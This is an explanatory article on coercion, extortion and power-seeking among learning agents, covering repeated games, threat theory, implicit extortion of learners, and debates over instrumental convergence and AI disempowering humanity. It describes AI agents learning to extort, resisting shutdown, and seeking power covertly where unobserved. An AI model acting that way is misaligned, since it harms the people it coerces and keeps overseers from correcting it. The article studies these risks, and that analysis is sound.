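# Coercion, power-seeking and domination among learning agents

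## Repeated games, learning and populations of agents

Researchers study coercion among learning agents in game theory and in multi-agent machine learning, where several programs learn in a shared environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and does better or worse as a result. It may be a ten-line program in a computer tournament, a neural network that plays a single game, or a language model that uses tools and messages to work through long tasks. Agents that learn by trial and error tend to repeat whatever brought them reward, and sometimes that means making another agent worse off until it gives way. They can therefore learn to make threats that nobody programmed. The open questions are how readily agents learn to coerce others, how much they can gain by it, and whether it could leave an AI system, or the people who run one, in control of everybody else.

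### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory rests on one small game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each pick a move, cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing what the other picks. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the 1980s, and that many later authors took over, the game looks like this, with the row player's points first:

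| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting (D) earns a player more whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it earns 5 points instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0, so D is the best response to both moves. A best response is the action that earns a player the most while everyone else's actions stay the same. For player $i$, it is the action $a_i$ that maximises the payoff $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

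Games like this are called mixed-motive because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would rather get 5 than 3.

### What repetition changes

Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who had developed the equilibrium concept, commented on the experiment and distinguished games of known length from games that might always continue for another round.

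If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it, since no later round remains in which to reward or punish. Both will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect from the start. This argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain of the other's certainty, which may be why real people so often ignore it.

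Now suppose that after every round the game continues with probability $\delta$, so that no round is known to be the last. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. This raises the player's expected total only when $2 > 3\delta$, or $\delta < 2/3$. Defecting forever raises it only when $\delta < 1/2$. So once $\delta$ reaches two thirds, which means a game of three rounds on average, a player can do no better against tit-for-tat than to cooperate throughout. Two tit-for-tat players are then in a Nash equilibrium in which each gets 3 points a round.

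Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that for any fraction between none and all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in that fraction of rounds. More generally, if the future matters enough, an equilibrium can support any achievable split, even a lopsided one, that gives each player more than the 1 point a round it could secure by always defecting. Repetition therefore makes unequal deals possible by the same mechanism that makes cooperation possible. Which outcome two agents reach depends on the strategies they start with and how they change them.

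Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that each move depends only on the previous round. Such a strategy can be written as four probabilities of cooperating, $(p_{CC}, p_{CD}, p_{DC}, p_{DD})$, one for each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move first. Always-cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Some strategies with probabilities between 0 and 1, called zero-determinant strategies, enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that for many purposes it is enough to study memory-one strategies in the infinitely repeated game.

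Over 100 rounds, the three simple strategies earn the following totals, with the row player's points in each cell:

| | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always-defect | 500 | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 300 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It either ties or loses by the 5 points the opponent gains by defecting in the round before tit-for-tat begins to retaliate. Yet it won the tournament in which Axelrod had game theorists' programs play one another in pairs, and then won a second one, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. It won because it collected 3 points a round with every program willing to cooperate and let defectors score few points.

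Tit-for-tat's reputation has slipped since. In a tournament held some twenty years later on nearly the same terms, it came fourteenth of fifty. It also copes badly with mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of making the wrong move, one mistake sets off a long run of alternating retaliation, and over a long game they average 2.25 points a round, the same as they would get by tossing coins. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that consistently did well. How well a strategy does, whether it is coercive or cooperative, depends on the strategies it plays against.

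### Three ways behaviour adapts

In a population under selection, each agent keeps a fixed strategy instead of learning, and strategies that score above the average become more common. The usual rule, the replicator dynamics, multiplies a strategy's share of the population by its score divided by the average score. If the three strategies in the table start with equal shares and everyone plays everyone for 100 rounds per generation, always-defect is narrowly ahead after one generation, with 35.1% of the population to tit-for-tat's 34.9%, because it exploits the unconditional cooperators. That leaves fewer cooperators to exploit, so tit-for-tat leads by 37.0% to 36.0% after the second generation, and the defectors' share shrinks from the third generation onward.

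The result depends on which strategies are available. In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a simulation that began with everyone playing at random and introduced new memory-one mutants every hundred generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of the runs had reached steady cooperation after ten million generations, but tit-for-tat or its more forgiving variants produced that cooperation in fewer than one in ten of those runs. In the rest, the population played something close to (1, 0, 0, 1), a rule that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

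Reinforcement learning changes an individual agent's policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe the learning loop in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm changes the network's weights to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The learning rate sets how large each change is.

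A simple learner in the prisoner's dilemma shows how a partner's strategy can shape what an agent learns. The learner has one adjustable parameter, $q$, its probability of cooperating in any round, and it changes $q$ in whichever direction raises its average payoff. Its average payoff per round is $5 - 2q$ against always-cooperate and $1 - q$ against always-defect, so it learns to defect against both. Against tit-for-tat the average is $1 + 3q - q^2$, which rises all the way to $q = 1$, so it learns to cooperate. The learner and its update rule are the same in all three cases, so the partner's strategy determines what it learns. An agent that understood this could take the other's learning into account when choosing its own strategy.

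In-context learning requires no change to a model's weights. A language model that reads the record of a negotiation can behave differently at the end than at the start, but the change lasts only while the record stays in its context. Much smaller networks can also learn this way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of their inputs so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly drawn memory-one opponents. The networks inferred from the moves which opponent they faced, without being told, and quickly moved to the best response within a single game. They were trained on one game and no language, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about any commercial model, though language models also routinely learn in context.

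The three processes can run at the same time, at different speeds. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained adapted in context within a game and through weight updates from one game to the next. A commercial language-model agent may adapt in context during a job and get new weights when its developer retrains it, while customers select among agents by keeping those that earn well and dropping the others. Coercion could arise through any of these processes. An agent might discover during a conversation that a threat works, training might reward threats until they become habitual, or agents that happen to make threats might outcompete the rest.

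### Why the environment keeps changing

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume a stationary environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same expected result. A maze fits this assumption, but another learner doesn't, because its behavior changes as it learns. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should learn to play paper. But the first player is learning too, and once it stops playing rock, paper is no longer the best response, even though the rules haven't changed.

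When two copies of the toy learner play each other, both start by cooperating half the time and average 2.25 points a round. If one learns to defect every time while the other doesn't change, the unchanged learner's average falls to 0.5, a drop of more than three quarters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes more generally how an agent's expected return can change because others have updated, even when the agent itself has not. If both learn, both drift to constant defection and 1 point a round each, since at every stage each gains by cooperating a little less. Researchers call such agents naive learners, meaning that they adjust their behaviour to raise their own reward and treat the other agents as fixed.

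A single learner only needs to converge on the best fixed strategy. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), most of what researchers know about that case no longer holds when several agents learn at once, because the best strategy keeps changing. This is usually called the moving-target problem. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the changes come from the other agents' structured learning, not from a random process such as white noise. One agent can therefore influence another, because its actions partly determine the recent rewards that shape the other's next policy.

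### From learned coercion to danger for people

The case for worrying about coercive agents is a chain of four claims:

1. Agents can learn to coerce, that is, to extract gains from others by threats.
2. Coercion pays: the agents that do it earn more than they would without it.
3. Coercive agents spread through a population, or gain control over the other agents in it.
4. This endangers people.

Weis and colleagues froze one of their adapting networks and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, taking the larger share of the reward. The frozen network was exploitable because it adapted so well. But when two networks that had learned to extort trained against each other, the pressure each put on the other pushed both towards cooperation, so the ability to extort did not by itself determine which one gained in the end.

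Earning more than one's opponents also doesn't guarantee that a strategy will spread. Always-defect never loses a match in the table above, but it declines in the mixed population because it drives out the strategies it exploits and then scores poorly against copies of itself. A coercive strategy might avoid this decline by leaving its victims just enough to keep them cooperating. It might also not need to spread if one agent using it can gain control of something that all the others depend on.

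A program that extorts points from another program does not by itself harm anyone. For people to be at risk, the agents would have to hold money, access or authority that people rely on, and either use the same methods on the humans who could stop them or serve a small group that uses the agents against everyone else.

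## What makes an act coercive

Philosophers use "coercion" to mean controlling what someone does by force or threats. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a shove or a prison cell as physical coercion, where the victim need not act. A robber's demand for money is volitional coercion, because the victim has to choose to hand the money over. A software agent could use force by shutting down a rival's server, or make a threat by charging the rival a fee to leave the server alone. Threats need more explanation because they work through the victim's own decision and closely resemble offers, warnings and ordinary bargaining.

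### The parts of a threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats between agents succeed, uses a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out Bob's money, though doing so costs her $500, and she threatens to do it unless he pays her $1,000. Her threat has four parts:

- a baseline, which is the $10,000 Bob would keep if Alice left him alone
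- a demand, for $1,000
- a conditional harm, the loss of everything Bob has, which follows only if he refuses
- a commitment, meaning whatever makes it likely that Alice would really press the button.

A threat is a commitment to make another agent worse off than a baseline unless it complies. Extortion is using a threat to gain something from another agent.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which shaped most of the later debate, sets a stricter test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, P coerces Q only if P wants to keep Q from some action, tells Q of a consequence that would make the action less attractive, and convinces Q. Q must also give up the action, at least partly to avoid the consequence. Nozick therefore does not count a threat that Q defies as coercion, and most later writers agree. For learning agents, it helps to distinguish making a threat from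 succeeding with it, since an agent that learns by trial and error will probably make some threats that fail before it finds one that works.

### Offers, warnings, bargains and retaliation

Threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their wallets, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without the holiday, like most people, so the travel agent is making an offer.

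By the same test, hard bargaining isn't coercive. If Alice demands nearly all that her car is worth to Bob, he may resent the price, but he can refuse and be no worse off than before. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and haggling have the same payoff structure, since in both cases two parties settle how much one will pay to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. They affect other people differently, though, because a reputation for paying extortioners attracts more of them, while people who want to trade seek out someone known for closing deals.

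A warning concerns a harm that the speaker won't bring about. If a friend tells Bob that his bank is about to fail, Bob may move his money as quickly as he would for Alice, but the friend won't make the bank fail if he leaves it there. Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that this difference matters even when both speakers are lying. He holds that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrongful in a different way.

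Punishment for defection is closer to coercion. A player using tit-for-tat harms the other player only after the other has defected, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls retaliation. Retaliation combines a demand (cooperate) with a conditional harm, so it has the structure of a threat. But the demand is for no more than an even share, and most agents are better off when others retaliate against cheats, which is probably why people tend to accept retaliation and condemn extortion.

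Plain exploitation doesn't involve a conditional harm. Always-defect scores 5 points a round against always-cooperate, but it makes no threat, because its next move doesn't depend on what its victim does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives a human example in which a passing boat owner demands an exorbitant sum to save a drowning swimmer. On accounts that define threats by rights, the boat owner neither threatens nor coerces the swimmer if refusing an easy rescue wouldn't violate the swimmer's rights.

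### The choice of baseline

All these verdicts depend on the baseline, which Nozick knew could be ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

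The problem with letting preferences decide every case is that a utility company would then be coercing customers by cutting them off for not paying, since they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard work, uses a moral baseline instead. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

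Neither a moral baseline nor a statistical one suits learning agents very well. Applying a moral baseline to a trading program requires a theory of what programs are owed. A statistical baseline uses past experience, which is easier to measure, but a coercer can manipulate it. An agent that attacks a rival every day for a month could then charge the rival for a day without attacks, and by the statistical baseline this would be a generous offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests as a default what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. For a would-be coercer, this is what it would do if it had no hope of changing the target's behaviour. Alice would then never press a button that costs her $500, so Bob's baseline is $10,000. The essay acknowledges that this default also has an odd consequence. A law that punishes people for walking past an accident technically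 becomes extortion if egoists would by default walk past. The test can therefore identify a threat, but somebody still has to judge whether the threat is justified.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity. Suppose one player defects in a third of the rounds and will defect forever if the other ever fails to cooperate. With the payoffs given earlier, this player averages 3.67 points a round and the other averages 2 by complying. The arrangement is a favour to the other player when compared with mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round, but a threat when compared with mutual cooperation, which gives each 3. Game theorists call such a strategy extortionate because it splits the gains over mutual defection unequally, so the victim of "extortion" in their results may still be better off than if both had always defected.

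### When the threat pays

Suppose Bob cares only about minimising his expected loss, and thinks that Alice will press the button with probability $p$ if he refuses. Refusing costs him $10{,}000p$ on average and paying costs him 1,000 for certain, so he pays when

$$10{,}000\,p > 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.1.$$

By this calculation, he should give in if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to carry out her threat, even if he thinks she is probably bluffing.

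Alice's side of the calculation depends on how often people in Bob's position yield. If she always presses the button after a refusal, and they yield with probability $y$, she gains 1,000 with probability $y$ and loses 500 otherwise. The threat is profitable when

$$1{,}000\,y - 500\,(1-y) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For any demand $d$, harm $h$ and cost of execution $c$, Bob pays when $p > d/h$ and Alice profits when $y > c/(c+d)$. Changing the demand moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

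| Alice demands | Bob pays if he thinks execution more likely than | Alice profits if Bob yields more often than |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $9,000 | 90% | 5% |

Bob can easily accept a small demand, but such a demand is hardly worth enforcing, and he has little reason to pay if Alice demands nearly everything. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion essay that works through the same example, proposes that extortion works well only if Alice stands to gain more than she risks, Bob would lose less by paying than he would still have at stake afterward, and the threat hurts Bob more than Alice. In the formulas above, the first condition puts Alice's threshold below one half, and the second puts Bob's below one half. When the demand is a simple transfer of money, these two conditions already imply that the threat hurts Bob at least twice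 as much as Alice.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also considers a counterthreat, giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 in total, and she profits only if Bob yields more than 71% of the time. Bob would lose $11,000, so once Alice has made a credible threat, he has slightly more reason to pay than he would without the button. The button protects him mainly by making Alice less likely to threaten him.

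### Why carry it out?

Once Bob has refused, Alice has $10,000 if she leaves the button alone and $9,500 if she presses it. Pressing can no longer get her the $1,000, so in a single encounter it is irrational. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he sets $p$ at zero and refuses. Alice can predict this, so she has no reason to make the threat. The same backward reasoning undoes cooperation in a game of known length. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, wrote about threats of this sort between countries, which commit a country to an action it might prefer not to take.

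Reputation can make the threat believable. If Alice expects to meet more people like Bob, pressing the button costs her $500 now but may persuade some of them to pay $1,000 each. Pressing it is worthwhile if it brings in more than half an extra payment on average. But such a reputation is hard to build. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a discussion of Schelling's best-known book, observes that each kept promise is evidence that the next will be kept, whereas a successful threat is never carried out, so even after four successes nobody can tell whether the fifth threat is a bluff. Alice has to carry out a threat now and then, or visibly invest in the ability to do so. A reputation for ruthlessness also puts off trading partners, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that in most cases these side effects hurt the threatener on balance.

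If paying once brings Bob two more demands of the same size, and he pays those too, giving in costs him $3,000 in total and his threshold rises from 10% to 30%. This is one argument for a policy of refusing all threats.

Alice could instead remove her own choice by connecting the button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop. Software makes this easier, since a program can show its code to the other party. But Bob might be a program too, and he might show code that never pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer to whether the ability to read each other's code favours the threatener or the target, even when both can predict each other perfectly.

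### Threats that nobody announces

Nozick's conditions require the coercer to tell the target something. Paul Christiano's *Implicit extortion* describes how a manipulator could get a target to comply without telling it anything. The manipulator wants the target to do something, such as make a payment or leak information, and can take a destructive action that, in Christiano's setup, hurts them both. It takes this action whenever the target fails to comply, and a target that learns from reward comes to comply because complying earns it more reward.

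Christiano gives an example in which a manipulator demands $100 and threatens an attack that would cost the manipulator $500 and the target $150. The target has learned that paying is cheaper, but it still refuses one time in ten because its learning algorithm sometimes tries other actions. Over ten demands, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, for a profit of $400. The profit would be larger if the target explored less, because it would refuse less often and the manipulator would carry out fewer attacks. The formula for Alice also implies a profit, since with these numbers she would need victims to yield more than 83% of the time, and this target yields 90% of the time.

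Teaching the target to pay could be expensive, because it often refuses early on and the manipulator has to attack often. Christiano's solution is for the manipulator to start with rewards, sending back $20 for every $10 it receives. Once the target pays regularly, the manipulator reduces the reward and increases the penalty for not paying. A learner that responds only to the difference in reward between paying and not paying has no reason to distinguish the early bargain from the later extortion.

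By Nozick's test this isn't coercion, because the manipulator never communicates a claim. But it has all four parts of a threat, with the reliable attacks in place of an announced commitment. The repeated games in the previous section work the same way, since the simple learner learned to cooperate by playing against tit-for-tat, without any communication.

A commenter on the post objected that without loaded words like "manipulator" the story describes almost any learning, including learning to carry an umbrella. The reply was that rain falls whether or not anyone would respond to it, while a threatener acts because it expects the target to change its behaviour. That seems right, but the learner can't detect this difference from its rewards alone. In another of Christiano's examples, the manipulator runs a grassroots smear campaign whenever a company changes its product, and the company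 may conclude that customers dislike change.

Christiano thinks people and organisations are vulnerable too, though vindictiveness gives people some protection when they notice what is happening. He doesn't consider implicit extortion an existential risk, because any agent can use it, so it needn't shift influence from some agents to others. A commenter suggested that it might shift influence if AI systems with harmful aims could plan over long periods and the safer ones couldn't. Christiano had said the problem should "wash out", but he then said only that it doesn't seem to have a big effect. That leaves open whether implicit extortion could contribute to control over people.

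### Threatening to pay someone

A threat can also work through a reward. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, start from a game in which the two players have no conflict at all. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Row plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and Right is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so both get 10. An outsider then threatens to give the column player 3 whenever it plays Left, unless the row player pays the outsider 2. If the outsider carries out the threat, the column player earns 11 from Left against Bottom and only 10 from Right, so it switches to Left and the row player's payoff falls from 10 to 6. Paying the outsider leaves the row player with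 8. The outsider could have demanded anything below 4, and any reward above 2 would have been enough to make the column player switch.

The outsider has to spend the 3 only if the row player refuses to pay. Handing over the reward then gains the outsider nothing, so the outsider has the same credibility problem as Alice. Ramírez and colleagues assume a binding commitment and suggest that smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically when set conditions hold, could supply one.

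They find that this scheme works in 56.25% of all two-player games with two actions each, namely those with a single stable outcome in which at least one player gets its best possible result. The prisoner's dilemma isn't among them, since bribing one player to cooperate would help the other. In a sixth of all such games, the outsider can harm the victim by rewarding it, because the reward leads the victim to make a move that provokes a damaging response. The proofs assume that players are purely self-interested and know each other to be rational, but real agents may behave differently.

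Ramírez and colleagues call this "non-coercive" because nobody gets punished, which describes the outsider's method. But the row player has a baseline of 10 and faces a demand for 2, a conditional loss of 4 and a commitment, so this is a threat under the four-part definition. An overseer who looked only for agents harming one another directly would miss it.

### A supplier who may lawfully stop selling

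Nozick pairs the slave case with one in which a drug dealer tells a regular, addicted customer that sales will stop unless the customer assaults someone. The customer expected to go on buying, so on the statistical baseline this is a threat. But nobody is entitled to a supply of illegal drugs, so on the moral baseline it is an offer of drugs in return for an assault. Under Nozick's rule, the baseline that counts is the one the customer prefers, presumably continued sales, so the proposal is a threat.

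In an ordinary commercial version, a wholesaler tells a shop it will stop deliveries unless the shop drops a competitor's products. Not every change for the worse is a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. A useful test is whether the wholesaler would stop deliveries even if stopping couldn't influence the shop. If the deliveries lose money, it would, and the shop is facing a hard bargain. If they make money, stopping is as harmful and pointless for the wholesaler as pressing the button is for Alice, and its only reason to threaten this is to make the shop obey.

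That makes the profitable wholesaler's ultimatum a threat even though the wholesaler may lawfully stop selling. Kiener gives a similar example of blackmail, in which someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but some philosophers hold that tying it to an unrelated demand is not. Language-model agents have acted out a supply cut-off similar to the wholesaler's in a simulated market.

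### Coercion by AI systems

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe AI-enabled threats against people and against other AI systems. A threat against a person might be to reveal private information extracted by AI surveillance tools. A threat against an AI system that works on someone's behalf might be to hack it and limit its resources or ability to operate, which would harm the person it works for. Hammond and colleagues worry that AI systems will get better at attacking, including attacking one another, without getting equally better at defence, and that coercion could then become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. They present this as a possibility and cite no incident of it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from AI, similarly lists more accessible methods of coercion and extortion among the possible results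 of AI systems interacting.

Alice's threshold depends heavily on what an attack costs her. If pressing the button cost her $50 instead of $500, she would profit as long as at least one victim in twenty paid. An attacker with costs that low could threaten people indiscriminately, carry out nearly every threat and still profit, so most of the damage would fall on people who had refused to pay.

Hammond and colleagues want designers to build AI systems that neither use coercive tactics nor give in to them. They link this to which commitments people should allow AI agents to make, because an agent that can commit to carrying out a threat can also commit to never giving in to one.

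## Power and domination among several agents

Alice has the power to wipe out Bob's $10,000 even if she never threatens to, and her threat works because she has that power. Researchers who study AI agents usually define power more broadly, as an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, while someone in handcuffs has little power because most goals become harder to reach. If power helps with most goals, agents that want very different things may all try to get it. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect AI agents to seek power without being told to.

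### Why it pays to keep options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy earns the largest possible total, with a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state $s$ is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

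$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can enter either shutdown, a state it can never leave, or a room with two states, A and B, where it can stay put or move as it likes. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's power in shutdown is 1/2, the average of one such number. Its power in the room is 2/3, because it can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If a very patient agent could stay in A but had to leave B after every visit, its power in A would be about 0.58.

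These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed, so Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument that works for any reward function. Take the rewards 3, 2 and 1 and assign them to the three states in every possible order:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best path for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
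| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

The room is better in four of the six cases. Whenever shutdown is better, swapping its reward with A's makes the room better, so shutdown can never be better in more than half the cases, whatever the three rewards are. With ten states in the room, shutdown would be better in only one case in eleven. The general theorem covers choices between two paths where one offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and possibly more. That path is then optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

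The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

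### Predicting agents whose goals are unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far the idea holds outside the reinforcement learning framework. His agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. He draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

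There are several ways to say that one range is wider than another, and they support predictions of different strength:

| Option X gives more power than option Y because | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and others too | more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and others too, once the outcomes are relabelled | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
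| X extends Y's range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | more likely to choose X than Y |

Survival nearly always gives an agent more power by the first test, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get whatever its death would bring about. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do.

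His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

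The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because such power is useful for almost every goal. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about an agent with a real chance of near-total control than about one in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want, such as a quiet life.

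### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal case nor the theorems show that AI agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale. According to Tarsney, he had already argued in 2024 that the theorems don't establish what their proponents want from them. Thorstad's target is an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, which predicts that by 2070:

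1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals people want them to have will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole is disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

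Thorstad concentrates on steps 3 and 4, because the usual arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence. He distinguishes the claim that power would help most agents reach their goals from the claim that most agents will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Steps 5 and 6 need a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

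Tarsney has a partial reply. An agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, but if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so on balance the more powerful option may still be the likelier choice. This reply works only if we are ignorant of the agent's goals, and Thorstad thinks we can learn a good deal about them from its training.

He accepts that training will leave agents somewhat misaligned, for example by making them place slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. But to disempower humanity willingly, an agent would have to care far too little about that result, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. He argues that the failures seen so far are much milder, and that many come from very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests but learned to hoard keys. He also asked GPT-4o whether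 it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

A defender could reply that training might reward power-seeking directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that seeking power often produces useful results, which training then rewards, and that punishing power-seeking when someone notices it could teach an agent to do it discreetly or where nobody is watching. This would explain how an agent could acquire the habit without an unusual final goal, but it doesn't show that the habit would grow to the scale step 5 requires.

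Thorstad's first objection to the theorem itself is that it is about avoiding shutdown rather than disempowering people. Avoiding shutdown matters to Carlsmith's argument mainly because it would stop people from switching off an agent that was already trying to disempower them. But an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have more power if it stayed on. Even a strong preference for keeping options open might not lead an agent to disempower people, since disempowering them could leave it with fewer agents to interact with and so fewer options. The best reply is probably that an agent that resists shutdown is dangerous whatever its goals, because nobody can correct its mistakes. That is a serious problem, but it falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

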